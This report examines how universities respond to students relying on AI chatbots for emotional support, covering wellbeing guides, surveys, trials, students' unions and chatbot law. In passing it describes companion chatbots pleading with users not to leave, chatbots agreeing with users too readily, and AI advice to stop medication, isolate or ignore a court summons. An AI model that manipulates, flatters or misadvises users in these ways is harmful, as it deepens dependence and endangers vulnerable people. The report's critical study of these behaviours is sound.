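The cause was a misunderstanding about what a setting shared, so neither the no-training promise nor the campus login would have prevented it. Washington University says its ChatGPT accounts are FERPA-compliant, except for Codex. A student might reasonably assume that the protection covers every feature in the account.

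A second report was less serious, on the available evidence. After someone claimed to have stolen OpenAI login details, the University of Oxford's *Guidance on recently reported alleged OpenAI data breach* passed on the company's statement that it had seen no sign that its systems had been compromised. Most Oxford users could log in only through the university, and Oxford told them they did not need to do anything.

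## What universities have done about dependence and isolation

Several commentators on British higher education say universities have paid far more attention to students who cheat with chatbots than to students who come to depend on them. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026), a commentary on a higher education news site, argues that most AI policy deals with assessment and misconduct, and that almost none of it covers when an anxious student should leave the chatbot and talk to a person. Phelan, in *Higher education needs a plan in place for student "pastoral" use*, makes a similar complaint and wants counsellors and pastoral staff to help write universities' AI strategies. These are informed impressions, as neither writer counted how many policies mention wellbeing or dependence.

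*The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* (Spacey, 2026) reports a survey of 128 of the roughly 800 members of the University Mental Health Advisers Network, who support British students with their mental health. Only 57% said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, and 29% were unsure. The question covered guidance of any kind, including rules on cheating, so the share whose university offers advice on dependence is probably smaller.

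Some of the existing measures steer distressed students towards other people before a chatbot becomes their main support. Others are meant to keep students doing their own work or to give them more reasons to meet each other.

### What Bath tells its students

Student support staff at the University of Bath wrote *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support*, a guide to personal use, with advice from the university's health researchers and feedback from students. Nic Streatfield, who directs student support, says the university produced the guide because students already use AI for wellbeing support. Staff recommend talking to a qualified person first but accept some low-risk uses of a chatbot.

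| What students can use a chatbot for | What they should not use it for |
|---|---|
| Listing concerns before a meeting with an academic adviser | Deciding whether they need urgent help |
| Finding words for how they feel | Support in a crisis or when thinking of self-harm |
| Organising a week of study, paid work and sport | Replacing a therapist, doctor or crisis service |
| Thinking of icebreakers for group work | Making important decisions |
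| General ideas for sleep, relaxation or stress | Sharing highly personal or identifiable information |

The University of Bath advises students to check any chatbot advice about medication, diagnosis, eating or abuse with a professional, and to ignore a chatbot that tells them to stop medication or isolate themselves. If using a chatbot leaves them more anxious, dependent, ashamed or isolated, the university advises them to speak to a person instead.

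The guide gives the emergency number, 999, for anyone in immediate danger. It also lists a 24-hour psychological support line, the Samaritans, a text service, the health service's urgent mental health line and campus security. Students who are distressed but not in danger can talk confidentially to Student Support.

Several of the permitted uses help students talk to other people, and some evidence supports this approach. In one of Dunn's experiments, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. A student who asks a chatbot to help her explain her problems to an adviser is doing something similar.

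The advice to watch for bad effects is less convincing. It may help a student who feels worse after chatting, but participants in the large French trial enjoyed their conversations and still became lonelier over four weeks. A student in their position could check her mood every evening and find nothing wrong. She would learn more by asking whether she had seen or messaged fewer friends this month than last.

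Bath hasn't reported testing whether the guide changes what students do. The university doesn't monitor private chatbot use, and warns that it can't guarantee the safety of AI advice even for students who follow the guide. It could run a fairly cheap trial by emailing the guide to a random half of its new students, then comparing loneliness, contact with friends and use of support services in the two groups a few months later.

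### Students who already rely on a chatbot

The University of Edinburgh published guidance in June 2026 that also covers dependence and companion chatbots. It tells support staff not to suggest that a student immediately stop using AI for support. Staff should instead find out why the student prefers it, explain the risks kindly and offer human help alongside it. This advice seems sensible, since only about half of the people in the Reddit accounts who tried to quit found that cutting down or stopping helped.

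Edinburgh also directs students to alternatives such as joining a society, forming a study group or attending a Digital Detox workshop. The workshop might help someone who keeps opening a chatbot out of habit, but it would do little for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

Some of the guidance is less sound. Edinburgh tells students that chatbots can trigger bursts of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and that this can become addictive. The research on chatbot dependence doesn't support such a confident claim. Edinburgh also advises students to put as much information as they can into a request, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about private details. Bath gives safer advice, telling students to leave out names, addresses and anything they wouldn't want stored.

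The University of Surrey's *AI and Mental Health* warns that relying on an AI companion can lead to isolation. As an alternative, it offers Wisdom, a free app that lets students reach human counsellors by live chat or video at any hour. One of the main reasons students turn to chatbots is that other help is closed at night, and the app addresses this. Surrey does not report how long students wait for a reply or whether those who use the app rely less on AI.

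Students also have to know that such a service exists. Wonkhe's commentary describes a 2026 survey by the research company Cibyl of 4,637 students and recent graduates, 17% of whom did not know of any support from their university. One respondent tried twice to book counselling, found no appointments and received only links to a wellbeing page.

### Counsellors and lecturers

Many young people who use AI for their mental health don't tell a doctor, so a counsellor may have to ask. One question at a first appointment would take little time and could reveal that a student talks to a chatbot for hours at night or has been following its advice about medication.

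Staff may hesitate to raise the subject. In Times Higher Education's *Universities must respond to students’ emotional reliance on AI*, an academic recalls a student who said a chatbot understood him better than his therapist because it remembered his stories. The academic didn't ask which chatbot, and both felt faintly embarrassed.

Advisers who ask students about chatbots also need to know what to do with the answer. When Spacey asked advisers what they had noticed about students and AI, they most often mentioned students using it like a counsellor or therapist. One mentioned a student using it as a form of self-harm, and wrote, "I feel we are not really ahead of this". Edinburgh's advice to staff would be a reasonable starting point for training, but nobody has shown that asking about chatbots improves students' care.

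Lecturers may need training too. In Cibyl's surveys, the share of respondents who had spoken to academic staff about their mental health rose from 10% to 16% between 2021 and 2026, while the share who had turned to friends, partners or colleagues fell from 57% to 47%. These figures fit the idea that chatbots are replacing friends, but the 2026 sample contained many more graduates and older people than the previous one, which may explain part of the change. Lecturers can do more for a distressed student if they have a named person to contact rather than only a web address.

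Dartmouth College has been building its own wellbeing chatbot, Evergreen. According to Times Higher Education's *AI should support student services, not impersonate them*, the college expected to spend 100,000 hours on its language and design. That is about 50 people working full-time for a year. The article recommends that university chatbots send students to human help at the first sign of risk, even if this causes false alarms. But when students already wait weeks for counselling, false alarms can lengthen the queue for everyone.

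### Students' unions

In Britain, many students take problems with money, housing or their course to an advice service run by their students' union. Greenwood (2026), who manages the service at Lancaster University Students' Union, argues in *The biggest risk to SU advice services is ignoring AI* that these services should shape how students use AI, since many will use it anyway. Greenwood cites a national poll in which 52% of people aged 18 to 24 had asked AI for advice or information about their problems.

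Greenwood repeats two cases of potentially costly AI advice reported by the charity Citizens Advice. AI told one person to ignore a court summons and steered another, who had better options, towards bankruptcy. A human adviser might also notice that a student who came in about rent was frightened of her flatmate.

Greenwood suggests that unions keep their web pages accurate so that students who search with AI get correct answers. Greenwood also suggests that unions use AI to write up case notes, so that advisers have more time for students. Any service that uses AI to help students would need a clear way to pass complex or worrying cases to a person. These are proposals, and Greenwood doesn't report results from Lancaster. Saving advisers' time would increase human contact only if the union kept the same number of advisers.

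Unions also run many of the clubs and societies where students make friends. These may do more to prevent isolation than better advice about AI would, but unions would have to reach students who don't normally join anything. Wonkhe's *One in six students use AI for comfort* (2026) is a briefing for unions on how to respond.

### Keeping students able to work alone

Universities have changed their teaching and exams more than their wellbeing services. In Stephenson and Armstrong's 2026 survey, 65% of British undergraduates said assessment had changed a lot in response to AI. Concern about cheating seems to explain much of this change, but exams without AI also give students a reason to learn to work without it.

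Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities keep teaching traditional skills such as essay writing, because students who already rely on AI may not have developed them. They also recommend setting some assessments without AI and others that expect students to use it. The assessments without AI would protect independent skills only if students practised those skills first, since an exam on its own may just show that a student can't write an essay.

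Iris, a programming tutor at the Technical University of Munich that gives students hints, is a clearer example of a tool meant to prevent reliance, but students learned no more with it than with ChatGPT. AI companies also sell such tools. Anthropic's version of Claude for universities has a learning mode meant to guide students' reasoning with questions, but a student who wants the answer can get it from another chatbot in seconds.

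Feedback from a lecturer may help more than restrictions on the chatbot. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients alone, with feedback from lecturers, with AI support, or with both. Students who had both did best, while those with AI support alone scored lowest and were the most confident. Their summary doesn't give the scores or the number of students, so it is hard to tell how large or certain the differences were.

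Contact with staff might also reduce how much students want to use AI. For Wonkhe's *Student AI use is being driven by deteriorating student-staff relationships*, researchers spoke to 15 politics students at the University of Nottingham. The students most often explained AI use by saying that relationships with staff had got worse. Fifteen students from one department can't show that this is the general cause, but their explanation is a reason to test whether more time with staff leads students to use AI less.

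Lecturers can require students to have some contact with staff. At Virginia Tech, visits to office hours rose in the semester when programming students had to come in to look through their marked tests. The rule wasn't meant to reduce isolation, and the visits may have been short. Still, under such a rule, students who would never come with a question have to meet a member of staff at least once.

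Required group work could also bring students together, but some students in the Pittsburgh focus groups had lost trust in their classmates because group members handed over AI-written work that the others had to check. A lecturer could have groups solve problems together in class, where they have to talk to each other, and ask each student to explain part of the solution aloud. Students whose disability makes speaking in front of others difficult would need an alternative.

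### What trials have tested

The table lists the trials that bear most directly on these measures.

| Measure | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily texting with another student | 296 new students in Canada | Less lonely after two weeks, unlike those texting a chatbot |
| Two weeks without AI assistants | 625 American adults, including a comparison group | Slightly less lonely, with more in-person contact |
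| Wellbeing app that encourages human contact | 486 American undergraduates | Small gains in mood and belonging, none detected in depression |
| Emails on using a chatbot as a tutor | Econometrics students in Chile | Higher exam scores |
| Tutor that gives hints but no solutions | 275 programming students in Germany | No more learning than with ChatGPT |

None of these trials specifically recruited students who were struggling to give up a chatbot, so a measure that helps most students a little could still fail the few who need it most. Wellbeing guides, detox workshops, questions from counsellors and better union websites could plausibly help, but the universities and unions that propose them have not reported any trials.

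### Pairing students by text

Paired texting would be among the easiest of the tested measures for a university to adopt. It could invite new students to join, match them at random and suggest that they exchange a few messages a day. The students would need no special software, and those with a job or a long commute could reply on the bus.

Running the scheme safely would take more work, because staff would have to deal with harassment, partners who stop replying and students who disclose that they are in danger. If 2,000 students joined and one pair in fifty raised a serious concern, staff would have 20 cases to handle. The students in the Canadian trial met briefly in a laboratory before they began texting, so a university that skipped this step might get weaker results.

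Gilani and Morgan (2026) point out in *From loneliness to belonging* that universities concentrate their support in the first weeks, although studies tend to find that students' sense of belonging falls during the first year. Students who arrive late because of visa delays, or who have jobs or caring duties, miss much of this support. A second round of matching in January could reach some of them.

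A texting partner won't meet every need. Gilani and Morgan cite an analysis of more than 18,000 British students in which over four in ten of those with a strong sense of belonging were also frequently lonely. They distinguish between lacking a wider group and lacking a close relationship. A partner on the same course might help a student find a wider group by introducing them to classmates, but two weeks of messages may not be enough to form a close friendship.

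Texting can be easier than meeting in person for students who are anxious, deaf or often ill. Students who struggle with reading or unclear social cues can find it harder, so universities could offer them voice messages or a scheduled call. Most respondents to Cibyl's survey preferred in-person buddy schemes to online ones, so pairs should also be able to meet in person.

### Taking breaks from AI

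The American experiment gives some support for short breaks, but a student who gave up AI on her own might find that her classmates still asked ChatGPT instead of one another. A university could avoid this by having a whole course work without AI for a week, with extra help sessions in the evening. Students would then have people to ask, and researchers could compare the course with similar ones that carried on as usual.

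An AI-free week could be hard on disabled students. Some of the advisers Spacey surveyed said that AI helps neurodivergent students break down questions, plan their time and manage their workload. Others had seen students stop using software that the government's Disabled Students' Allowance pays for, because universities sometimes classed it as generative AI and the students feared punishment. A badly explained AI-free week could cause the same confusion.

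Exemptions would help, but if only disabled students could use AI, their classmates might work out who was disabled. It would be better to make the whole week voluntary and let anyone keep using the tools they need without giving a reason. This would do less harm, but the results would be harder to interpret because the students most attached to a chatbot would be the most likely to keep using it.

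Students with little time need similar care. A student who works until ten at night can't attend an evening help session, and without AI she may finish her assignment later or not at all. Lecturers could set less work that week or hold the sessions during normal class time.

### The request for national research

In their March 2026 report, Stephenson and Armstrong asked the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce to support research on students who use AI for company, advice or relief from loneliness. The Taskforce answers to a British minister and includes mental health experts, people with lived experience, and representatives of universities and government. A senior university leader endorsed the request in HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026).

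The request fits the job of the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce, whose *Terms of Reference* (2025) require it to identify gaps in the evidence on student mental health and publish a progress report by September 2026. Neither the terms nor the taskforce's *Notes of Taskforce meeting held on 10th October 2025* (2025) mention AI, but both predate the request.

The Taskforce does not appear to have responded publicly. According to Wonkhe's *The mental health taskforce has no budget* (2026), it has no budget, so it may also be unable to pay for a large study. The Bath researchers' new study of several universities should give better figures than their first survey, but researchers would still need trials to find out which responses work.

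### Product design and the law

Universities don't control whether a companion chatbot pleads with students not to end a conversation, how often ChatGPT agrees with them or what it remembers. They influence AI companies mainly through the accounts they buy, and students can use other accounts. Companies also have a commercial reason to win students over early. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* describes OpenAI's university product as an attempt to keep students as customers when they start work.

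The University of Edinburgh gives students a checklist based on principles from the charity Mental Health UK. It includes whether clinical experts have tested a chatbot and whether its makers keep monitoring it. The university acknowledges that the answers may be hard to find. A student who is upset late at night is also unlikely to look for them before using a chatbot.

Some American states have begun to regulate these products. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if users could reasonably believe they are talking to a person. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. People harmed by violations can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs over repeated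 conversations, so it may also apply to some general-purpose chatbots.

The law does less to prevent dependence in university students. Companies must remind users to take a break at least every three hours, but only users they know are under 18. Almost all university students are older, and one who chats for an hour every night wouldn't get a reminder anyway. Illinois has banned the use of AI as stand-alone therapy, but students there can still tell ChatGPT about a panic attack.

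### Whether universities should restrict adults' use

Most university students are adults and can decide for themselves whom or what to talk to. A university that tried to limit their private conversations with chatbots would be treating them like children and would have to monitor them to enforce the limit. The limit could also take away the only support some students have at night. Students who never learn to manage their own use at university may find it harder to do so afterwards.

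This is a strong objection to bans on personal use, but most measures universities have tried are not bans. Bath offers advice, Surrey offers a counsellor and Edinburgh tells its staff not to demand that students stop, so students can ignore all three measures.

Coursework is different because universities already decide how students must show what they have learned. Banning chatbots from an exam is no more paternalistic than banning textbooks, provided that disabled students can still use the tools they need. The rules also have to be clear. In Spacey's survey, 38% of advisers had supported students punished for using AI, and some described severe distress among students who felt falsely accused.

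Hale (2026), in *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked*, reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. Some may use chatbots only because their classmates do, and would happily stop if the others did too. A student can't bring this about alone, but a lecturer can by agreeing with the class to do certain assignments without AI. This argument justifies shared rules for a course, but not control over students' private use of chatbots.
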